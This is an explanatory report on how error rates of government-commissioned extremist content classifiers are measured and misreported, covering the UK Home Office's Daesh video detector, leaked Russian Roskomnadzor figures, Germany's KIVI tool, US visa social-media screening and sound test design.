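# Error rates and drift in extremist content classifiers commissioned by states

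## What are state-commissioned extremist content classifiers, and how are their errors counted?

An extremist content classifier is software that labels online text, images, audio or video as terrorist or extremist material. It is state-commissioned when a government has built it, paid for it or required its use by law. Social networks, video sites and file hosts run these classifiers because users upload far more than human moderators could review. Classifiers make two kinds of error: they flag some harmless material, such as a news report that includes a propaganda clip, and they miss some real propaganda. A wrong flag can get a lawful post or a whole account removed, while a miss can leave a recruitment video online.

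Governments support these tools in three ways. The simplest is to pay for one, as the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, did with a detector of Islamic State videos that it announced in 2018.

A government can also require companies to use a tool. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can issue a Technology Notice. According to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026; CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse), a notice can require a social media service to use accredited technology to identify terrorism content and swiftly take it down. For terrorism, this power covers only content that users communicate publicly. Accredited technology meets the standards in the UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), published on 4 September. Under the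 EU's regulation on terrorist content, services that authorities find to be exposed to such material must take "specific measures", which may include automated tools.

Governments also press companies to act without legally requiring it. After the London Bridge attack of June 2017, the British prime minister, Theresa May, accused the internet and its big companies of giving extremist ideology "the safe space it needs to breed", a charge that the interviewer put to Facebook's Brian Fishman in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*. In the same month, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), through which companies share fingerprints of known terrorist files. Tools that companies run under such pressure are at the edge of the definition, since no law requires them.

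Some measures carry legal weight without being mandatory. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on additional safety measures, dated 16 November, recommended that service providers match uploads against known terrorism content. The recommendation will become part of a code of practice once it has passed through Parliament. A provider that follows the code counts as complying with its duties under the Act. A provider may use another method, but must keep a record and explain how that method meets the duty.

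### Matching known files and classifying new ones

Nearly all of these systems use two techniques. Ofcom's *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024), a consultation paper, distinguishes tools that match uploads to already identified items from tools that can also flag previously unseen items.

In matching, once moderators have identified a propaganda video, a program converts the file into a short string of digits, called a hash, and adds it to a list. The service then computes the hash of every new upload and looks for it on the list. With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel produces an entirely different string, so a trivial edit defeats the check. A perceptual hash stays similar when someone crops, compresses or recolours the picture, and the program reports a match when the distance between two hashes falls below a set limit. Matching can go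 wrong because two unrelated pictures may have similar hashes, or because somebody may have put a harmless file on the list. Bickert and Fishman (2018), in *Hard Questions*, a post by two of Facebook's policy managers, reported that the company was by then hashing audio and text as well as images and video, and sharing the results through GIFCT.

A classifier in the narrower sense is trained on examples that people have labelled. It scores each new item by how closely it resembles the terrorist examples, rather than checking it against a list. Facebook's version in 2018 assessed posts for signs of support for ISIS or al-Qaeda, and its separate experiments in identifying violating text worked across 19 languages. Ofcom thinks hash matching should do better on known material, and that a classifier is the appropriate tool for unknown material, because hashing can't find what is not on the list.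 Services commonly run both, along with keyword lists and lists of banned web addresses, and use the results of each to inform the others.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have changed the second technique. A moderator can give such a model the policy in words and ask whether a post breaks it, whereas an older classifier needed a new set of labelled examples. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. It compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only if it consistently beats the existing methods. Meta listed improvements in scams, adult solicitation and impersonation, but gave no figure for terrorism.

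### From upload to appeal

Suppose a user posts a two-minute video with a caption. The service first computes hashes and checks them against its lists. If nothing matches, a classifier scores the video, the caption or both, for example from 0 to 1.

To act on the scores, the service has to choose one or more thresholds above which the system flags an item. Facebook in effect used two in 2018. The system immediately removed posts with very high scores. Bickert and Fishman wrote that the company did this only where it expected the tool to be more accurate than its human reviewers. Most other suspect posts went to specialist reviewers, who took the highest scores first. Facebook credited this ordering with cutting the time that user-reported terrorist content stayed up from 43 hours in the first quarter of 2018 to 18 hours in the third. Posts with low scores stayed online unless someone reported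 them.

Human review matters more for terrorism than for some other illegal material, such as indecent images of children, which are illegal whoever posts them. A rifle in a photograph or a slogan in a caption is only a hint that a post is illegal, and the companies that answered Ofcom's information requests said they often paired terrorism detection with human reviewers for this reason. UK law does not require the pairing, and a service can comply with a Technology Notice by using the accredited technology alone or together with moderators. How much review is enough depends partly on the tool's settings. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, written for the matching of intimate images, ties the share of detections that people should check to how far the provider can rely on its matches.

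Meta is replacing people in this step with software. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would cut its use of outside moderation firms. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, language models have already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta says people still make the final decision when a user appeals the disabling of an account. If similar models do both the flagging and the review, the review may repeat the original error, though nobody has published a measurement of this for terrorist content.

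Users can appeal after a removal, and Facebook held back its automatic removals until it had extended appeals to terrorism takedowns. Appeals correct only wrongful removals, because nobody appeals over a propaganda video that the system missed. Even users whose posts were wrongly deleted may not notice, or may not want to draw attention to a terrorism flag. The number of successful appeals is therefore a poor guide to the number of mistakes.

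### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Every item that passes through a tool ends in one of four ways. A true positive is a terrorist item that the tool flags, and a false negative is a terrorist item that it misses. A false positive is a harmless item that it flags, and a true negative is a harmless item that it leaves alone. The usual measures are fractions of these four counts, and they differ mainly in what they divide by:

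- Recall is the share of all terrorist items that the tool flags. Its complement, the false negative rate, is the share that it misses.
- The false positive rate is the share of all harmless items that the tool flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are terrorist content.
- Accuracy is the share of all items, of both kinds, that the tool labels correctly.

The table gives invented figures for a service that receives 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are terrorist content. The base rate, the share of all content that is terrorist, is therefore 0.1%. The two columns show the same tool at different thresholds.

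| | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 90 |
| False negatives | 40 | 10 |
| False positives | 20 | 810 |
| True negatives | 99,880 | 99,090 |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0.02% | 0.81% |
| Precision | 75% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 99.94% | 99.18% |

Lowering the threshold finds 30 more terrorist items but flags 790 more harmless ones. No setting of this tool reduces both errors at once, so its developers would have to build a better tool to do that. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, an article from a British society for technology law, describes false positives as collateral damage to lawful speech and argues that it does not take many of them to make the interference legally disproportionate.

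The left-hand column does far less damage if flagged items are deleted instantly, but the right-hand column may be the sensible choice if a person looks at each one and the service can pay for 900 reviews instead of 80. Ofcom found that some developers tuned for precision because they relied heavily on the tool's output, while others accepted low precision because reviewers would clear the false alarms. The second group still described their tools as accurate. Reviewers see only flagged items, so the ten items missed at the lower threshold stay up unless a user reports them.

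The low precision in the right-hand column comes from arithmetic more than from bad engineering. A false positive rate of 0.81% sounds small, yet it applies to 99,900 harmless items, and the 90 correct flags disappear among the results. If *b* is the base rate, then

precision = (recall × *b*) ÷ (recall × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*)).

If the base rate rises tenfold, to 1%, and the tool and threshold stay the same, precision rises from 10% to about 53%. Precision therefore depends on where a tool is used, and a figure from one service is a poor guide to the tool's precision on another where terrorist content is rarer.

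A classifier's false positive rate also depends on the mix of harmless material it is measured on. Ofcom uses the term "near-neighbour" in the annexes to its 2024 consultation for harmless content that shares telling features with illegal content, and gives religious content as an example for terrorism. A tool may flag many sermons but almost no holiday photographs, and a single false positive rate averages the two.

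### Why accuracy alone misleads

In the table, a program that flagged nothing would score 99.90% for accuracy, higher than the tool that finds 90 of the 100 terrorist items. Ofcom gives a smaller example with five illegal items and 95 harmless ones. One tool labels 90 of the 100 items correctly, including all five illegal ones, and scores 90%. Another labels everything harmless and scores 95%, even though it misses all five illegal items.

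The other measures distinguish the two tools. The first has a recall of 100%, a false positive rate of 10 in 95, or about 10.5%, and a precision of 5 in 15, or one third. The second has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because it never flags anything. Since terrorist content is a tiny part of what people post, accuracy mostly reflects how a tool treats harmless items, and a government or company that quotes only accuracy gives almost no information about how well the tool detects terrorist content.

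The F1 score and the Matthews correlation coefficient are better single measures. The F1 score, twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, is 0.67 for the left-hand column of the table and 0.18 for the right. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts. Ofcom warns that both measures can mislead when there are very few true positives, and concludes that no one metric is enough.

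A correct error rate can still mislead readers who mistake its denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) said that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was an error. It also said that wrong removals were less than 0.1% of all content users produced. The share of removals that were correct is precision. The 0.1% figure is close to a false positive rate, because nearly all content is harmless, and it looks much more comforting. But Meta counts its content in hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* later put precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. All of these figures pool every policy, so they don't show how often terrorism removals are wrong. None of them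 measures recall.

Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for a very brief part of the last quarter of 2025.

The proactive rate, a popular statistic, is the share of removed items that a platform found before any user reported them. Facebook put its rate above 99% for ISIS and al-Qaeda content in the second and third quarters of 2018. The rate does not measure error, and a platform that mistakenly deleted a thousand news clips before anyone reported them would raise it.

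All the measures so far give every item equal weight, whether a million people saw it or none. Bickert and Fishman raised a similar objection to judging Facebook by how long posts stayed online, because a post may collect many views within minutes or sit unseen for months. They wanted measures of exposure. By that standard, a tool with modest recall that catches the widely shared videos may do more good than one with high recall that misses them.

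### Who decides the correct label

Each of the four counts depends on someone knowing which items are terrorist content. Ofcom notes that terrorism has no universally accepted definition, so people may contest the labels in a test set.

Legal definitions of terrorism content vary by country. In the UK, it is content that amounts to an offence listed in the Online Safety Act, such as offences connected with banned organisations, encouraging terrorism or information useful to a terrorist. The service needs only "reasonable grounds to infer" that an offence is present, a lower bar than a criminal court would apply. Lists of banned organisations also differ. In 2019 the UK banned the whole of Hezbollah, the Lebanese political and armed movement, while the EU's list then named only its military wing.

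Platforms write their own rules. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations* page bars content that praises, supports or represents people or groups engaged in terrorism or organised hate, but such praise may be legal where the user lives. A removal can therefore be a true positive under the company's policy and a false positive under the law. Meta's precision figures count a removal as correct if it follows Meta's policies. Those policies also change. In March 2026 the company announced a new definition of "Violence Inducing Entities" and said it would now remove content about QAnon and Antifa when it appears together with signs of a threat.

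People who apply the same rule can still disagree, because much depends on context that the post does not contain. The same footage may be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another. Changes in how reviewers label posts can also change the measured rates. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of bullying rose on Facebook, and that of nudity and graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributed the increases largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how samples were labelled.

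The effect on an error rate can be large. At the stricter threshold in the table, the tool flagged 80 items, and 60 of them were terrorist content. Suppose 15 of those 60 praise a group that one country has banned and its neighbour has not, and break no other law. The tool's precision on the same 80 flags would then be 75% in the first country and 56% in the second.

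## What accuracy have governments claimed for their own tools?

Few governments have published error figures for the extremist content tools they pay for. The UK did so on 13 February 2018 in a Home Office press release, *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, about software that detects propaganda videos by Daesh, the British government's name for Islamic State. The ministry said that in tests the tool could "automatically detect 94% of Daesh propaganda with 99.995% accuracy", and that if it analysed a million randomly selected videos, "only 50 would require additional human review".

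The 94% is the tool's recall, the share of Daesh videos it flags. The 99.995% is the share of harmless videos it leaves alone, so its false positive rate is 0.005%, or 50 in a million. Calling the 99.995% "accuracy" invited confusion, and the headline of SiliconANGLE's *UK government says its AI can spot online extremist propaganda* (2018) gave the accuracy as 94%. Faculty's *Flagging extremist content online* (2018), a blog post by the London company that developed the tool, then called ASI Data Science, defined both figures properly three days after the launch.

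### How ASI built and tested the tool

ASI received £600,000 of government money, according to the FactCheck team at the British broadcaster Channel 4, which examined the claim. Officials mainly wanted to help small sites, which often lacked the resources to build a detector. By their count, Daesh supporters used more than 400 platforms in 2017, 145 of them for the first time in the second half of the year. Earlier research had found that a third of links to Daesh propaganda spread within an hour of its release and most within two hours, so the Home Office wanted sites to check videos during upload. Amber Rudd, then Home Secretary, did not rule out a law to make companies use the tool.

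ASI trained the model on over 1,000 Daesh videos, using only the files and no data about who had uploaded them. Faculty's *Home Office*, an undated account of the project, describes how the company looked for typical songs, imagery and individuals, transcribed the speech, and combined these signals in one classifier. John Gibson of ASI told FactCheck that the company had deliberately concentrated on official or quasi-official releases by Daesh media agencies, which the Home Office cared about most. The 94% therefore probably applies to these polished productions. It is unknown how well the tool finds homemade clips by individual supporters.

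According to Faculty, the target for false alarms came from engineers at YouTube, who told officials that they would consider such a tool feasible only if it wrongly flagged no more than five videos in 100,000. To test the model against that standard, ASI spent several weeks downloading the first few thousand videos uploaded to the internet in every hour of the day, so that no time zone or weekday would dominate the sample. The Home Office's chief scientific adviser vetted the procedure. Random sampling of this kind is a sound way to estimate how often a tool wrongly flags ordinary uploads.

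The model gives each file a probability of being extremist. ASI ran it on about 100,000 files kept out of training and plotted a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows recall against the share of harmless files correctly left alone at every possible threshold. ASI then picked the threshold that gave 94% recall and left 99.995% of harmless files alone. It accepted a lower recall to reduce false alarms, which would otherwise have overwhelmed a site's reviewers.

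Choosing the threshold this way tends to make the tool look more accurate than it is. A rate of 0.005% on 100,000 files is about five wrong flags. If a developer picks a threshold because only five harmless files in the sample scored above it, that low count is partly luck, and the next 100,000 files may contain eight or ten. Developers avoid the problem by fixing the threshold first and then testing it on fresh files. ASI may have done so, since Faculty's later account gives the sample as hundreds of thousands of videos, but the company doesn't explain how the two samples relate. That account is also imprecise about details. It says the press descended on the company in the weeks after Theresa May issued an ultimatum to technology companies at the United Nations in September 2018, although the Home Office had announced the tool that February.

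There is less information about the 94%. Faculty doesn't give the number of Daesh videos in the test or say whether they came from the same months as the training videos. The dates matter because a series of official releases may reuse footage, songs and logos. If ASI split one collection at random, the test videos would have closely resembled the training videos, and recall on the group's next release could be lower.

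### Why 50 was the wrong number of videos to review

The Home Office and ASI admitted to FactCheck that the line about human review was incorrect. The 50 videos are the harmless ones that the tool wrongly flags, and reviewers can't pick them out without looking at everything it flags, including the real propaganda. In FactCheck's example of a million videos that include 100 by Daesh, reviewers would have to look at about 150. The exact figure is 144, because a tool with 94% recall misses six of the 100.

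The workload therefore depends on the base rate, which the press release left out, and so does precision. If a site receives *N* videos and a share *b* of them are by Daesh, the tool correctly flags 0.94 × *bN* videos and wrongly flags 0.00005 × (1 − *b*)*N*. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels *N* and leaves

precision = (0.94 × *b*) ÷ (0.94 × *b* + 0.00005 × (1 − *b*)).

The table applies this to a million videos at four base rates. The last two columns compare the Home Office tool's accuracy with that of a program that flags nothing.

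| Daesh videos per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Accuracy of the tool | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,400 | 50 | 99.5% | 99.935% | 99.000% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 95% | 99.989% | 99.900% |
| 100 | 94 | 50 | 65% | 99.994% | 99.990% |
| 10 | 9.4 | 50 | 16% | 99.995% | 99.999% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes from row to row, because almost all the videos in every row are harmless, but the number of correct flags falls. With ten Daesh videos in a million, about five in six flags are wrong, and a program that flagged nothing would be more accurate than the real tool.

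The tool is more accurate than a program that flags nothing only when more than half of its flags are correct, because each correct flag removes one error and each wrong flag adds one. This requires more than about 53 Daesh videos per million. Below that rate, the program that flags nothing is more accurate, even though the tool still finds 94% of the propaganda.

Neither the Home Office nor ASI gave a base rate for any real site. If 1,000 of the five million videos uploaded to a site in a day were Daesh videos, the base rate would be 200 per million and precision about 79%. Daesh videos probably made up a much higher share of uploads on the small hosts the group favoured, so the tool's precision should have been higher on those sites, for which the government intended it, than on a large general platform.

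Faculty's estimate of the workload has the same gap, because it counts only wrong flags. For a site with five million daily uploads, the company calculated 250 wrong flags a day, which it thought one analyst could check. At two minutes a video, that would take a little over eight hours. But if 100 in every million uploads came from Daesh, the tool would also correctly flag 470 videos a day, and checking all 720 would take 24 hours.

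Critics made the opposite mistake by applying the rate to too much content. Red Herring's *Criticism of the UK's Anti-Terror Tool is Shortsighted* (2018) repeated an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that the tool could wrongly flag 50,000 items a day on Facebook. At a false positive rate of 0.005%, the tool would have to scan a billion harmless items a day to make that many errors, but ASI had designed it for video and audio files, not for every post and comment.

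The error continued to appear after the correction. A government review that Middle East Eye quoted in late March 2018 again said that only 50 videos in a million would need human review. It also said that the tool could screen "all of Daesh's video propaganda" within two hours, although the tool missed 6% in its own test. The press release on the government's website still contains the original sentence, and its update history lists only the date of publication. In May 2022 Faculty repeated the error in *Stopping the spread of online Daesh propaganda*, a case study for the technology trade association techUK, which said that a site with five million uploads a day would have only around 250 videos flagged for review.

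### News, prayer and war footage

FactCheck also asked ASI whether the error rate was higher for particular kinds of video, such as footage of the war in Syria. Gibson said this was possible but that he did not "know with confidence", and that ASI had trained the model "very intensely" to prevent it. The company had also tested the tool on the examples it was most likely to misclassify, but neither ASI nor the Home Office gave the results.

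The false positive rate for one kind of video can be much higher than the average. Suppose that 10,000 of a million uploads are news from the Middle East, Islamic prayer or war footage, and that all 50 wrong flags fall on them. The false positive rate for those videos would be 0.5%, a hundred times the published average. Faculty later wrote that the model could tell terrorist messaging from legitimate prayer videos and news coverage, but it gave no error rate for either.

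Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, doubted that software could make these distinctions. YouTube's system had wrongly deleted some of his videos the year before. He told FactCheck that telling the factions in Syria apart takes people who know the situation on the ground, which changes quickly. The UK had banned groups other than Daesh, including Kateeba al-Kawthar, a separate armed group that wanted an Islamic state in Syria. Flagging one of its videos would be an error for a tool that detects Daesh propaganda but correct for one that detects terrorist content. ASI did not explain how it had counted such videos.

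### What became of the Home Office tool

In 2018 the Home Office said it would share the method with smaller companies, and Rudd planned to discuss support for Vimeo, Telegra.ph and pCloud on a trip to Silicon Valley. Faculty later said the ministry had offered the tool free to "a host of smaller social media platforms", but did not name one that installed it. In the techUK case study, Faculty reported that law enforcement had been the main user and the British police were using the tool to find and analyse terrorist material on the web. The large video platforms had built their own classifiers.

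Faculty credits the project with pushing them to do so, and cites YouTube's report that AI removed more than 80% of violent extremist content before users flagged it. That figure is a proactive rate for YouTube's own system, not an error rate.

By 2022 Faculty had extended the model to al-Qaeda propaganda and from video and audio to images and text. The case study nevertheless gives only the 2018 figures, citing the BBC. Those figures are a poor guide to the extended tool, because ASI tested only its detection of Daesh material in audio and video files. The base rate of terrorist material also differs between police searches of the web and a site that screens every upload. Faculty continued to advertise its Home Office work in *Stay one step ahead of harmful and illegal content*, a page aimed at counter-terrorism agencies. Neither the company nor the ministry appears to have published a later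 test.

### Russia's leaked precision figures

The other government figures became public through a hack. In November 2022 the Cyberpartisans, a group of Belarusian hackers, announced that they had copied internal files from the General Radio Frequency Centre, which monitors online content for the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor. *Inside the Censorship Machine* (2023), by the Russian investigative outlet IStories, includes a table from an internal presentation the centre made in January 2022, comparing a neural network with the older method of searching for listed keywords. The centre labelled the figures "accuracy", but they measure precision, the share of automatic finds that a person then confirmed as violations.

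| Type of text | Neural network | Keyword lists |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 79% | 34% |
| Drugs | 72% | 78% |
| Suicide | 60% | 50% |
| Right Sector (a Ukrainian nationalist group) | 20% | 30% |
| ISIL (Islamic State) | 14% | 27% |

The neural network did worst on the two extremist categories, and keyword lists did better on both. About six of every seven texts the neural network flagged as ISIL material were not violations. The comparison with keyword lists is not quite fair, because the keyword figures come from social networks and the neural network's come from results on Yandex, the Russian search engine. The two sources may have had different base rates.

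The Home Office tool would also have a precision of only 14% on a site with about nine Daesh videos per million, so that figure doesn't prove that the Russian software was worse. But a search engine returns pages related to the query, so its results probably contained a far larger share of ISIL material than a random sample of uploads would. If so, the Russian network's false positive rate was much higher than 0.005%. The table contains neither the false positive rate nor recall, so there is no way to check.

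In February 2023 the General Radio Frequency Centre launched Oculus, a system for finding banned images and videos. Meduza's *Russian authorities announce launch of Oculus* (2023) reported official claims that Oculus could analyse more than 200,000 images a day, whereas staff had been processing an average of 106 illegal images and 101 illegal videos by hand. DFRLab, a research group that studies online influence and surveillance, reported in *Russia takes next step in domestic internet surveillance* (2023) that the centre also said Oculus would identify faces "under a beard or a mask". The centre gave no error rate for any of these abilities.

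The leaked files give reasons for doubt. The contract to build Oculus was worth about 58 million rubles, or roughly $783,000, and gave the developer only from August to December 2022. Outside experts thought it impossible to build such a complex system in that time. IStories found a demonstration from February 2022 in which, according to its presenters, a mock-up recognised cut wrists, banned symbols and a masked person. The presenters showed no results for protests, the system's main target. Journalists at the Russian outlet Mediazona also examined the files. *Inside Russia's internet monitoring* (Litavrin and Frenkel, 2023) describes a presentation by the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, which had researched the design. In one example, the software classified the NATO emblem as a symbol of the criminal underworld. One mistake in a demonstration does not establish an error rate,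 but it is odd that the institute showed it to officials.

A high precision figure for Oculus would not by itself show that it detects terrorist content accurately, because the regulator's list of violations also includes calls to demonstrate, cartoons of the president, comparisons of the president to Hitler or a werewolf, and pictures of men wearing make-up. A reviewer who confirms that a flagged cartoon mocks Vladimir Putin counts it as a correct detection.

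The number of blocked pages does not measure an error rate either. Roskomnadzor blocked 1.289 million pages in 2025, 59% more than in 2024 (The Moscow Times, *Russia Blocks Record 1.3M Web Pages in 2025*, 2026). The regulator did not attribute the rise to any tool, and part of it came from categories where the government had tightened restrictions, such as LGBTQ+ themes, where blocks rose 269%. According to a Ukrainian government body cited in Ukrinform's *Russia planning to introduce AI-powered internet traffic censorship*, Roskomnadzor planned to launch an AI filter for internet traffic in 2026 at a cost of 2.27 billion rubles.

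### KIVI in Germany

Germany's media regulators use a tool called KIVI to look for illegal content online. The regulator for North Rhine-Westphalia commissioned it from the Berlin company Condat, which began work in 2020. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Effective media supervision on the net* dates KIVI's regular use to 2021. All 14 of the country's media authorities now have it. KIVI is only marginally relevant here because it covers hate speech, depictions of violence, pornography and violations of human dignity, but not terrorism as such.

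The Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia claims in *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech* that KIVI checks more than 10,000 public profiles and websites a day and finds potential violations more efficiently than manual review alone. The software assigns each find to a likely category and can blur disturbing pictures before staff open them. Staff then review every find, mark confirmed cases in the tool and pass them to the legal team. Unconfirmed cases go back into the tool as corrections.

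This routine produces the two numbers needed to calculate precision, confirmed finds and reviewed finds, but the regulators don't appear to have published them. In January 2026 Robert Eschricht, a member of Berlin's state parliament for the right-wing AfD party, asked how many of KIVI's finds staff had judged relevant under media or criminal law, by year and by offence. The regional regulator, which has used KIVI since 2022, told the state government that it kept no such breakdown, and no breakdown of the cases it had sent to prosecutors or of the sites that produced the most finds (state government's answer in Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Telemedienaufsicht*, 2026). The regulators keep KIVI's keyword lists secret so that site operators can't adapt to them.

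Recall is harder to measure, because KIVI's misses are not included in its feedback unless someone samples the pages it does not flag. A tool that learns mainly from rejected finds may become more precise over time while still missing the same kinds of content.

The best-known figure for KIVI is a count of violations. According to *KI hunt for hate*, an article from the fact-checking organisation Mimikama, the German regulators identified more than 500 violations and reported them to the European Union within a month of the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. The figure shows that the regulators could find many illegal posts during a crisis, but not how many harmless posts staff had to read to find them or how many illegal posts the regulators never saw.

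### Screening visa holders' posts in the United States

The US government uses this kind of software to screen people rather than uploads, and a wrong flag can lead to someone losing their visa. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described "Catch and Revoke", a State Department programme to cancel the visas of foreigners who appear to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, which included AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. A senior official said that a post could be grounds for revocation if it seemed to endorse the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and looked "pro-Hamas". The official also argued that it would be negligent to ignore public information that AI tools can find. None of the officials gave an error rate.

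The published figures are again counts of cases. Jackson Lewis' *'Catch and Revoke' Program Takes Off*, a note by a US law firm, gave an early total of about 300 revoked visas. It is unclear how many of these cases began with software. Evidence from a 2025 trial, summarised in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Landmark trial ends with court's ruling to come*, showed that the team of officials who chose which protesters to investigate relied mainly on Canary Mission, a pro-Israel website that lists people it accuses of anti-Israel speech. The team wrote around 200 reports from a list of 5,000 names. Amnesty International says that Babel X, a commercial product in use, assigns a sentiment and a likely intent to people's posts. Sentiment is a weak proxy for support of terrorism, since an angry post about the war in Gaza may not endorse any group.

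The programme has since grown. IANS's *US defends wider social media visa checks* (2026) reported in August that the State Department was defending its online screening after a report that the government was extending it to more visa categories, including those for foreign journalists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sets out the case of three labour unions suing over what they call mass surveillance of lawful speech by "AI and other automated technologies" in *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025). On 1 October 2026 a federal judge, Alvin Hellerstein, refused to dismiss the suit (EFF, 2026).

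An official evaluation of earlier US tools was unfavourable. After the San Bernardino attack of December 2015, the Department of Homeland Security ran several trials of social media screening, which its inspector general reviewed in *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017). In a trial that began in April 2016, the immigration service asked applicants to volunteer their user names and ran these through a tool from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Officers checked the same names by hand. The accounts the tool found did not always belong to the applicants, so the immigration service concluded that the tool was not viable for automated screening and that manual review identified accounts better.

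The inspectors' main criticism was that nobody had defined success beforehand. The immigration service complained of the tool's low "match confidence" but had never set an acceptable level. The public version of the review blacks out the number of accounts found. The department accepted the recommendation to set measurable standards and pointed to an independent assessment of such tools. The inspectors received that assessment too late to analyse it but thought it could supply useful benchmarks.

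These trials exposed an error that tools for removing videos don't make, which is matching a person to the wrong account. Software that assesses whether someone supports terrorism has to find their account first. If it picks a stranger's account, it can flag the wrong person even when it classifies every post correctly.

False positives also add up when a tool judges a person by many posts. The Brennan Center's *Timeline of Social Media Monitoring for Vetting* estimates that roughly 15 million people a year must disclose their social media accounts when they apply for a US visa. Suppose a tool checked 100 harmless posts by each of them and had the Home Office tool's false positive rate of 0.005% per item. If the errors were independent, each applicant's chance of at least one wrong flag would be 1 − 0.99995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.5%, and the tool would wrongly flag about 75,000 people a year. In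 practice, the errors would probably cluster on applicants who often post about the Middle East, so the tool would flag fewer people but flag many of them repeatedly. An officer could easily mistake the repeated flags for stronger evidence.

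## What kind of test would establish an error rate?

Among the government tools described so far, only the Home Office's had a published test on a random sample of uploads, though ASI gave few details of how it measured recall. In a sound test, the testers define what counts as terrorist content, draw a sample that resembles real traffic, and ask several experts to label it without seeing the tool's output. They fix the threshold before they look at any results, then report each error rate with its margin of error, separately for each language and type of content.

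### Defining the target and drawing the sample

The definition has to specify which law or policy applies, which kinds of file count, and whether the testers are counting uploads or views. Its wording can change the totals substantially. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) had the language model Gemma 4 search the same 200,000 documents using three definitions of extremism. It picked out 195 documents under the British government's definition and 301 under one by the researcher J.M. Berger, which centres on hostility between an in-group and an out-group.

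Testers should draw the sample at random from the traffic the tool will screen, because that preserves the real proportions of holiday videos, sermons and news. But a random sample contains very little terrorist content and few of the harmless items that most resemble it. In the annexes to its 2024 consultation, Ofcom proposed a compromise that would apply if it made independent testing part of the accuracy standards. The test data would be mostly harmless, but with more illegal material than services normally carry and extra harmless items that closely resemble it. Testers can use this mixture to measure recall and the false positive rate on each kind of harmless item. To calculate precision or an overall false positive rate, they have to weight each group back to its share of real traffic.

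### How many harmless items a test needs

To show with 95% confidence that a tool's false positive rate is below 0.005%, the Home Office figure, testers need to run it on about 60,000 harmless items and find no errors. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors on *n* harmless items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.00005, that chance falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 60,000. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate consistent with zero errors at this confidence level is 3 ÷ *n*. If the tool makes one error, testers need about 95,000 items.

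Measuring the rate takes far more items than showing that it is below a limit. The margin of error around a small rate is roughly 1.96 × √(*p* ÷ *n*). For that margin to be a fifth of the rate itself, testers need

*n* = 1.96² ÷ (0.2² × *p*) ≈ 1.9 million.

A tool with an error rate of 0.005% would make about 96 errors on a sample of that size. On 100,000 files, roughly the size of ASI's test, it would make about five, and five errors are consistent with a true rate from 0.0016% to 0.012%. On a site with 100 Daesh videos per million, that range would put the tool's precision between 45% and 85%.

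Testers can estimate the tool's false positive rate without labelling all 1.9 million items by hand. Because nearly all uploads are harmless, they can run the tool on everything and have experts check only what it flags. The few terrorist items it misses hardly change the number of harmless ones.

But each language and type of content needs its own sample. If 1% of uploads are war reporting, a random sample of 60,000 uploads contains only about 600 of them. A tool could make no errors on the whole sample and still have a false positive rate of up to 0.5% on war reporting. To rule that out, testers would have to collect another 60,000 news clips.

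### Labels that experts dispute

Several experts should label each item, because experts often disagree. They should not see the tool's score, which could influence their judgement. Researchers measure agreement with kappa statistics, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection* (Felser, Spranger and Siegel, 2025) describes the test for a contest between programs that analyse German text. The organisers took 11,551 tweets from the network of a group regarded as right-wing extremist. Four students or research assistants in digital forensics labelled each tweet for calls to action, attacks on Germany's democratic order and approving statements about violence. Agreement between them, corrected for chance, was low (kappa of 0.38 to 0.42). The organisers then dropped the tweets on which no majority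 agreed, about 5% of the total for violence and 19% for attacks on the democratic order. Those were the hardest cases, so scores on the remaining tweets probably overstate how well the programs would do on everything the network posted.

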